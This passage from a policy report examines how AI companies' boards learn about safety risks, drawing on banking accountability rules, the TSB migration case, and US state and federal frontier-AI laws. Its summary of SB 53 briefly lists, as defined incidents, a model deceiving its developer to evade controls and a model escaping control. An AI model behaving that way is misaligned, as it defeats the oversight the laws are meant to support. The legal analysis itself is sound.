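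Public benefit status therefore mainly helps cautious directors, who can cite the statute if investors complain that they delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. It barely changes the risk of a Caremark claim against a board that never asks about safety.

Safety would probably count as mission critical at a company that builds frontier models and little else. Alphabet could argue that such models are only one of its many businesses. But Stanford Law School says the test is whether a risk is central to operations, whatever else the company sells. The Boeing ruling supports this, since Boeing also had large defence and space businesses. As of May 2026, however, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about a failure to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

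### Whether a safety framework becomes a matter of law

If a company ignores its own voluntary safety framework, shareholders are in roughly the position of the SolarWinds plaintiffs, who could cite good advice that nobody was legally required to follow. California's SB 53 changes this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stanford Law School concludes that, for companies under SB 53, overseeing AI safety risks is now partly a matter of complying with a statute. If so, a suit over AI safety would resemble the Boeing case more than the Citigroup case.

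The inference is sound but limited. If a framework requires a certain test before release and the company skips it, the company has violated SB 53, and directors who knowingly allowed that could not defend it as a business judgment. But SB 53 sets no particular standards, so a developer that promises only to "consider" test results can consider them, release the model and stay within the law, even if the release turns out to be a disaster. More precise promises give shareholders more to enforce, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

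The breach also has to be connected to the loss. Glasscock doubted that the connection was close enough when outside criminals caused the harm. On that view, directors would be at less risk of liability if a terrorist misused a model than if the company's own AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, because in the second case the company's own product would cause the harm, as a defective aircraft does. Even then, a shareholder would have to show that the company broke its framework or some other law and that the directors acted in bad faith.

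Stanford Law School says that a board that knew about SB 53 and ignored it has a bad-faith problem, but that a board whose lawyers never told it about the law does not. That seems too lenient to the uninformed board. Not having been told about listeria did not protect Blue Bell's directors, because their failure to arrange to be told was itself the evidence against them. A board that runs a frontier AI company and has never asked which safety laws apply to it would be in a similar position.

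Stanford Law School also advises company lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance obligation. This would make it harder for directors to claim later that they had not understood, but it cannot make a voluntary standard binding.

### What directors would have to show

Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI changes the evidence but not the legal standard. Directors will still be liable only if they acted in bad faith, but software increasingly determines which risks get noticed. If an AI developer uses a model to summarise its safety logs for the board, the directors may need to show that they asked how the information left out of the summaries is selected.

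Suppose the directors of the invented company read the draft report, which said that all models were below threshold, and did nothing more. A Caremark claim against them would almost certainly fail, because they had a reporting system and received no warning from it. The officer who knew about the two overdue repairs and the researcher's objection, and chose to leave them out of the report, would be in more danger under the McDonald's ruling.

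Suppose instead that the report had included the repairs and the objection, that the company's framework required the repairs before any release, and that SB 53 applied. Directors who approved the release without asking about any of this would have ignored a clear warning that the company was about to break the law. The fuller report is better for safety, but it exposes the directors to more legal risk than the misleading one did. They can't avoid that risk by refusing all reports, since that would be the first kind of breach, but they could accept thin ones without asking for more, and after SolarWinds a court would probably let them.

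## Named executives and signed statements in banking

Delaware courts rarely hold executives liable for careless oversight, because liability requires bad faith. Financial regulators go further by requiring companies to name in advance who is responsible for a risk, or requiring executives to sign a statement about it. British regulators can fine the named person for carelessness alone. The most developed examples of these rules are the UK's Senior Managers Regime, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, and the certification of accounts under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

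### Statements of responsibilities and reasonable steps

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, British regulators found it hard to prove that any one executive was to blame for a bank's failure, because committees had made many of the decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave towards customers and markets.

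A bank's most senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start work. The bank submits a statement of responsibilities for each of them, along with a map of how the managers' responsibilities fit together. If customers lose access to their accounts, the regulator can look up who was responsible for the computer systems.

To hold that person liable, the regulator must prove that he or she did not take "reasonable steps" to ensure that his or her part of the business followed the regulators' rules. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before it took effect. The regulator considers what a competent person in the same job would have done with the same information. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) explains that it also considers how long the manager had been in the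 role and when he or she could have acted. Neither a manager's honesty nor a disaster at the bank decides the outcome by itself.

The rules on statements of responsibilities have loosened. Since April 2026, banks have had up to six months to send the PRA an updated statement after a significant change, and they need to send only the latest version. Under proposals published in October 2026, they would keep current versions internally and stop resubmitting them, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The regulators would then depend on a bank's own records to establish who was responsible when something failed.

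### The TSB migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, describes in detail how a weak assurance reached a board. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, was still using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries (together called SABIS) would build and run. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers.

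Abarca was chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt service.

He had reasons to doubt that SABIS was ready. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that services already running on the new platform had suffered faults, some of which testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. That month the chief risk officer also warned the board in a report that TSB still did not understand the risks it faced through SABIS and its suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

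On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the planned migration, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS also reported that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed their own readiness. It had asked for those confirmations only the day before. The fourth arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

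Abarca's attestation to the board, dated 17 April, covered SABIS in one paragraph, which repeated SABIS's expectation that it would be ready and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the directors considered a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. SABIS's letter was in an electronic data room with the other evidence but not in the board papers, so the directors relied on Abarca's paragraph.

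TSB moved its systems that weekend and had no practical way to reverse the move. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and the disruption affected 1.9 million customers. TSB took until December to resolve it.

Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims or simply passed them on. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, but he did not ask for an updated letter with the results. The PRA concluded that he had relied too heavily on a document that was partly a statement of good intentions. He could use SABIS to do the work, but he remained responsible for finding out whether it was ready.

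The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. It then reduced the fine to £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income, because he settled early. A Delaware court would almost certainly have dismissed a claim based on the same conduct.

The direct causes of the breakdown, however, were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA says Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it doesn't show that a more demanding request to SABIS would have uncovered those faults.

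TSB used the three lines model of oversight, and its consultants produced more than 40 reports on the programme. But each person in the reporting chain vouched for the one below, and the board received the most confident version of the suppliers' statements, without their caveats.

### New York's annual report and signature

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, took effect in 2017, and the department strengthened it in 2023. Each company must appoint a chief information security officer. New York DFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines this officer as a qualified person responsible for overseeing and carrying out the company's cybersecurity program.

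Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*, this officer must report in writing to the company's senior governing body, usually the board, at least once a year. Where they apply, the report must cover:

- the security of the company's systems and confidential data
- its policies and procedures
- its material cybersecurity risks
- the overall effectiveness of the program
- material incidents during the period
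- plans to repair material weaknesses

Besides making periodic reports, the officer must report material problems promptly. Because the rule prescribes what the periodic reports must contain, an officer who leaves out a serious incident breaks the rule even if the report arrives on time. The 2023 amendments also require the board to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary.

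By April 15 each year, the company must also send the department a separate signed statement. It must either certify that the company materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet, describe the failures and give a timetable for fixing them. The company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief both sign the statement, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

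The original rule provided only for a statement of compliance, so a company with one serious unrepaired fault had to sign a false statement or file nothing. Now two executives can instead sign an honest statement that lists the faults and commits to a date for repairing them. This design is better for AI companies than a simple declaration of compliance, because a company that tests its models thoroughly will usually have faults to disclose.

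Penalties have mostly fallen on companies rather than on the executives who sign the certifications. For example, in 2022 the cruise operator Carnival, which held New York insurance licences, agreed to pay the New York Department of Financial Services $5 million over cybersecurity failures that included three years of improper certifications.

### Signing the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders claimed not to have known what their accountants were doing. To address that excuse, Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

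Despite the words "to their knowledge," an officer who arranged not to receive important information would be signing a false statement about the company's controls, because the two officers certify that they are responsible for those controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the officers, and have evaluated whether they work. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers or others with an important role in those controls. The Federal Trade Commission later adapted this kind of certification to privacy in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, now Meta.

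Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so willfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million. Prosecutors still have to prove that the officer knew the certification was false. Richard Scrushy of the health-care company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to be tried under this provision. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

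Many companies ask lower managers to sign internal certificates before the two officers sign the public one. This can reveal problems, since a division head who refuses to sign will attract attention. It can also create the kind of chain that failed at TSB, where each signer relies on someone else's signature and nobody checks the evidence.

In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the leaders of several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts. Studies disagree about whether investors learned anything from these first certifications. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that they were a non-event for the stock market. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found unusual gains in the shares of 42 bank holding companies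 when their chief executives certified. Banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to interpret than other companies' accounts, so a signature may have reassured bank investors more. Neither result shows that certification prevented fraud.

### Evidence on risk officers and risk committees

Research on banks offers better evidence about reporting lines than anything available for AI companies. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), the best-known study, examined just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. It scored the strength of each bank's risk management with an index that was higher if the bank had a chief risk officer, that officer was among its best-paid executives, and the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Its measures of risk included tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days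 in a year.

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. The study covered 372 US banks and had data on risk officers for a smaller group. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher returns on equity and smaller share price losses in 2007–08 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.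 The study measured performance, which is only an indirect sign of risk.

Both results may reflect the kind of bank that hires a strong risk officer. Cautious directors will probably appoint a powerful one and also avoid dangerous loans, so their bank might have done just as well in a crisis with a weak risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by using the previous year's index and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. That comparison can't remove the effect of a new chief executive who cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. The bias can also hide a real benefit, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer to manage it.

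The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a fairer test because it required large US bank holding companies to have a risk committee on the board, whether they wanted one or not. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that establishing a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. *The Effects of Enterprise Risk Management on Firm Performance* (Pagach and Warr, 2010) also found little change at 106 companies that announced hiring a chief risk officer. Some companies' earnings became steadier, but most other measures barely changed. Pagach and Warr cautioned that their tests may have been too weak to detect an effect.

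Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee can be valuable without lowering risk, because its job is to keep risk at the level the board has chosen. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence overall. Better reporting gives directors more control, and how they use it depends on how much risk they are willing to accept. That may be enough for a bank, since shareholders bear much of the loss. But an AI company's directors could be well informed about a risk that falls mostly on other people and still choose to take it.

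### Paperwork and scapegoats

British firms have complained for years about the cost of the regime, and the government now largely agrees. The Treasury and both regulators want to halve the burden. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms described having to update statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations and changes in reporting lines. Others wanted to keep the legal requirements, arguing that these stop responsibilities from being diluted inside a firm.

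Certifying less senior staff costs more than naming a few senior people, and accounts for much of the regime's cost. Under the Certification Regime, firms must confirm every year that these staff, around 139,000 people in sensitive jobs, are fit to do their work. The certificates are unrelated to executives' signed statements about compliance. Some firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. Katten reports that the FCA puts the annual cost of the whole regime at £434.5 million and expects its proposals to cut that by about 53%, or £230 million. Abolishing the staff certificates accounts for £133 million of the saving.

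The October 2026 proposals would also let the chairs of the board's audit and risk committees and the head of internal audit take up their posts without the regulator's prior approval. Their firms would vet them and notify the regulator, and they would remain subject to the same conduct rules. Lawyers have warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The change would not apply to the chief risk officer.

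Another proposal would remove the category of senior manager that Abarca belonged to, which covers executives responsible for areas that no other category includes. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would have to reassign those responsibilities to other senior managers, who could rely more on delegation to show that they had acted properly. A bank's technology chief may fall under a separate category for operations, so someone in Abarca's job might still be covered. Still, responsibility would move to more senior people who know less about the details, and more delegation would make it harder to show what they should have checked.

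These changes are not yet in force. Many depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was still before Parliament in November 2026. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and apply them about six months later, according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

One objection to the regime is that a regulator can scapegoat one executive for a failure that many people caused. The TSB case partly supports this objection. The PRA fined the bank £18.9 million, but the notice to Abarca contains no finding against the directors, who accepted a single paragraph about their most important supplier. But the two regulators have also used the regime against a bank's most senior executive. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. Regulators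 must also prove that an executive failed to take reasonable steps, which protects those who did their jobs properly.

Official reviews have been favourable. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving individuals' behaviour, and the FCA's *CP25/21* (2025) reports general agreement that it was meeting its objectives. But these opinions come mostly from regulated firms, which may not want to tell their supervisor that its main tool for holding them accountable doesn't work. The reviews suggest that firms object much more to the forms than to the principle of naming someone, but they don't show that banks had fewer failures because of the regime.

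### What AI companies lack

Bank executives sign statements about quantities that are measured in agreed ways. Accounting standards determine what counts as a profit, outside auditors apply the same standards, and regulators define capital and overdue loans. But two AI companies can run the same hacking test with different tools and amounts of effort and get scores that can't be compared. An executive who signed a statement that a model was "safe" would therefore be certifying very little.

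An AI company's chief executive and head of safety could already sign a narrower statement, following New York's example. Each year they would certify that the company had followed its own safety framework, or list where it had not and when it would correct the problem. The value of this certification would depend on how specific the framework was.

Banks also have long records of losses. Ellul and Yerramilli could use 16 years of data on loans and share prices, covering a severe crisis. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so researchers cannot repeat that study on AI companies, and boards have little history to check their risk officers' estimates against.

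The most important difference is the supervisor. The PRA had warned TSB and Abarca that the bank might be especially vulnerable to disruption. It could obtain the letters Abarca relied on for his assurance and judge whether a competent technology chief would have accepted them. California's attorney general, by contrast, was only recently looking to hire an AI expert.

The PRA's published guidance had even given poor monitoring of an outside supplier as an example of what a senior manager might have to answer for. An AI company's head of safety has no such guidance on, say, how far to trust an outside evaluator who has cleared a model after a week of testing. A regulator applying the reasonable steps test to AI would need to publish examples first. Otherwise, the first executive it fined could fairly object that nobody had explained what the reasonable steps were.

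## California's quarterly report to officers and directors

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to pass certain employees' warnings to company officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law places much lighter demands on company leaders than the banking rules do, because it doesn't name a responsible executive or require anyone to sign a statement. The quarterly reporting duty takes up two sentences of a long statute and is narrower than it first appears.

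### What the law requires

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The quarterly reporting duty covers only frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

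Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code requires a large developer to give certain employees a reasonable way to warn the company anonymously. Every month, the company must tell the person who gave the warning how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once each quarter, it must share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors. If a warning alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

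This exception only removes the duty to share the warning with the accused person. It doesn't prohibit sharing it, so a company could still show its chief executive a complaint about the chief executive. The law also doesn't specify who prepares the material for the board. If the accused officer's own staff do it, the exception gives little protection to the employee who gave the warning.

Only "covered employees" have a right to the channel. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which fall into four groups:

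- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death, injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

An employee who tests models for hacking skill is clearly covered. Other employees still have the right to report violations of the law under an older whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5. LawAI thinks they can probably also use the internal channel to report violations, but Section 1107.1 entitles only covered employees to anonymity and monthly updates.

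The employee giving the warning must also believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's rules on frameworks, incidents and public statements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

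An employee who thinks a test was careless would therefore have to connect it to a possible catastrophe or a broken rule. But the employee only needs to believe in that connection in good faith, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. The law protects a report to the attorney general only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. The difference makes sense, because a company can look into a weak suspicion privately and with little trouble.

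SB 53 does at least require large AI developers to have part of what Boeing's board lacked, a system for receiving employees' safety complaints.

### One warning, from the employee to the board

Suppose the invented company is a large developer whose safety framework requires certain repairs before any release. On January 12, 2027, the safety researcher who objects to the new model submits an anonymous warning that the company is about to release it with two of those repairs unfinished. Breaking the framework would violate SB 53, so her warning qualifies. The company had already sent its directors the first-quarter report of warnings on January 5.

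The first monthly update is due by February 12, and it could be one truthful sentence reporting that the investigation is continuing. The company releases the model on February 15, which it can do because SB 53 doesn't require a company to finish an investigation before a release. In March the researcher learns that managers consider the repairs complete. If the company keeps to a three-month schedule, the directors receive her warning and the managers' response on April 5, which is 83 days after she wrote it and seven weeks after the release.

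They could receive it even later if "quarterly" means once in each calendar quarter. A company could then share warnings on January 5 and not again until June 30, and the researcher's warning could take 169 days to reach the board. If major releases are about 110 days apart, the figure Gomez and colleagues use, the company would have released another model by then.

Reports to the state are due sooner. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. State officials could therefore know about an incident for weeks before SB 53 entitles a director to read an employee's warning about it.

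The company's lawyers are free to call the directors on January 12, and a well-run company would have a rule for urgent cases. SB 53 doesn't require such a rule, though New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies does.

SB 53 doesn't require the directors to discuss the warning in April, record a decision or reply to the researcher. But Delaware's duty of oversight creates some pressure to act, and SB 53 makes it harder for directors to claim that they never received a warning.

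### What directors may never see

If no covered employee submits a warning during a quarter, the company has nothing to share, even if its models did badly in safety tests. SB 53 doesn't entitle directors to test results, the status of safeguards or the company's own risk assessments. A board that receives nothing also can't tell whether employees are satisfied or someone failed to forward their warnings. Directors could solve that problem by asking for a written statement every quarter, even when there were no warnings.

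SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This can matter well before the public sees a model, because companies use new models for their own research and programming. Directors can ask for the same summary, but the law doesn't require anyone to give it to them.

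The only other provision relevant to the board concerns the safety framework, which must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The ninth is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the others. A company could probably satisfy this without mentioning the board, for example by writing that its head of safety supervises the process and reports to the chief executive.

If a company's framework promises that a board committee will review every risk assessment before a release, skipping that review would violate SB 53, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. California's strongest possible duty to report risk to directors is therefore one that a company adopts voluntarily. The company can later remove the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty gives lawyers who already prefer vague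 frameworks because of Delaware law another reason to leave the board out.

### Who could enforce the duty

The $1 million penalty doesn't apply to the quarterly duty to share warnings with directors, which is in the Labor Code. The penalty is in the Business and Professions Code and covers four failures: not publishing or sending a document required by that part of the law, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework.

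Enforcement of section 1107.1 depends instead on lawsuits by employees. A court can order the company to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. A covered employee can also ask a judge for an injunction, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. In principle, the researcher could get a judge to order the company to pass her warning on to the directors.

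An employee would have trouble finding out whether the directors had seen her warning, because the monthly updates must cover the investigation and the company's response but don't have to say whether they have. If she did find out that the company had withheld it from them, she would probably have to give up her anonymity to sue. Most of the section's other remedies concern retaliation, so they may help her keep her job but don't get the warning to the board. For example, if she shows that the warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

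Another gap is that Section 1107.1 protects employees who report violations of SB 53's rules in the Business and Professions Code, but not those who report violations of Section 1107.1 itself. An employee who reported that the company was hiding warnings from its directors would have to rely on the older whistleblower statute.

The attorney general might be able to enforce this requirement through California's general unfair competition law, which allows suits over unlawful business practices, because SB 53's employee remedies add to those in other laws. The case would be simpler against a company that publicly claimed to send every warning to its board and didn't. That claim could be a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which does carry the $1 million penalty.

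As of December 2026, outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply with SB 53's quarterly duty, because companies don't have to publish or file what they send to directors. The first official reports under the law, due from January 1, 2027, won't show this either. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about employee reports that the office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents, but neither office has to count warnings that stayed inside a company.

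### SB 1047 and its signed statement

Other measures on frontier AI differ sharply in what they require of company leaders.

| Measure | Role of officers and directors | Report inside the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Receive warnings; a senior officer signs a yearly statement | Staff warnings, quarterly | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Receive warnings | Staff warnings, quarterly | In force |
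| RAISE Act (New York) | None | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Receive summaries | Summaries of staff warnings, quarterly | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | None | None | Not enacted |

The quarterly duty came from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), whose final text contained a stronger version. Contractors, subcontractors and unpaid safety advisers could also have used the anonymous channel, and they could have reported a violation of any law or a failure to tell employees about known risks. Companies would have had to keep the warnings and responses for seven years, whereas SB 53 sets no retention period. Those records would have helped a shareholder or regulator establish later what the directors knew.

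SB 1047 also put the quarterly duty in the same chapter as the rest of the bill, any part of which the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce. SB 53 moved the duty to the Labor Code, leaving the attorney general no direct way to enforce it.

The vetoed bill would also have required a yearly statement of compliance to the attorney general, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier draft required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but the final text dropped that penalty. The statement would have had to assess how much harm the model could cause and how likely it was that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent it. The signing officer would also have had to describe how they verified compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and any outside parties relied upon.

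That last requirement addresses the failure at TSB. An officer in Carlos Abarca's position would have had to write down that the only evidence was a letter from the supplier. The attorney general might then have asked why the officer hadn't looked further. But the statement would have gone to the state, and the bill didn't require the company to show it to the board.

SB 1047 would have required companies to designate senior personnel to monitor and report on how the company carried out its safety protocol. The bill didn't specify who would receive those reports. Each year, an outside auditor would have examined whether these people had real authority.

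SB 53 omits the signature, the senior personnel and the audit, but keeps a narrower version of the quarterly duty. This fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state measures up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. The quarterly duty may have survived because forwarding complaints to directors places very little burden on a company.

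### New York and Illinois

New York's law has no equivalent of California's duty to report to officers and directors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026, which brought it close to SB 53. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices "in detail", which is slightly more than California requires. The developer must send a state office a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. It must also give the office the names of three contacts, none of whom has to be an officer. The act does not mention directors or create a channel for staff to raise concerns.

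The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover failures to follow the framework, so a New York company that promised its board regular reports would have to deliver them, as in California. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

New York could still end up with the stronger rule. The office that will administer the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, and the amendments give the department broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires yearly board reports and signed statements from financial companies, which gives it a tested model for a similar rule on AI developers. But it may not have the power to impose those duties on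 them, because on internal governance the act requires only that companies describe their practices.

Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois requirements as going beyond California's approach. The Illinois version may be weaker on one point, because SB 53 requires companies to share the warnings themselves, while a summary could present the managers' view of a complaint instead of the employee's.

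Illinois goes further on audits. An independent auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. The same phrase appeared in SB 1047's audit rules. It doesn't specify a job title or a reporting line to the board, but a company that had put nobody senior in charge would have to explain that to an auditor. An auditor examining internal controls might also notice that warnings weren't reaching the directors, which is hard for outsiders to discover at a California company.

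### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would require far more outside checking than any of these state laws, but no reporting to directors. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, does not mention directors, corporate officers, internal reports or a channel for staff. A company's framework would have to explain its internal governance, as in California, and an annual audit would assess whether senior personnel had the authority to carry out the framework, as in Illinois.

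The bill would add a second check for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to report at least every six months on whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The organization would send the report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, and the company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any faults. This report could be the best account of AI risk a board ever received, but the bill doesn't specify who at the company should read it. A compliance manager could receive the report and draft the reply without any director seeing either. Adding the words "and its board of directors" to the delivery requirement would fix this.

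California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, also proposed using private verifiers. The original bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act would create personal liability in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model under the bill, anyone who willfully violated the order, or directed others to violate it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An executive who told staff to keep the model running could therefore go to prison, even though the bill would not require anyone to warn that executive about the danger beforehand.

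The bill would also override state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill's own wording is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits, or report incidents to government. A rule about what employees tell their own directors doesn't clearly fall under any of these. However, the disclosure provision covers disclosure to the state, the public "or other person", and a company could argue that this includes a director.

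Even if California's channel survived, it would lose much of its purpose. Employees can use it to report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53's rules on frameworks, incidents and public statements. If federal law displaced those rules, employees could use the channel only to report catastrophic dangers. The researcher in the example could no longer base her warning on the company's failure to follow its framework. The federal bill would make that failure a violation of federal law, but it wouldn't give her a way to report it to the directors. The bill would leave in place general laws that don't single out AI developers, presumably including California's older whistleblower statute and Delaware's duty of oversight.

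In September 2026 OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then add a requirement to report to the board.

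## The EU code of practice and the management body

The European Union's code of practice goes into more detail than the American laws about who inside an AI company should oversee, manage and check the risks of its models. Companies can decline to sign the code, and it doesn't specify how often directors must hear about those risks.

### The AI Act and the code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole could spread widely. Developers must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties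 fall on the company, and none mentions its directors.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

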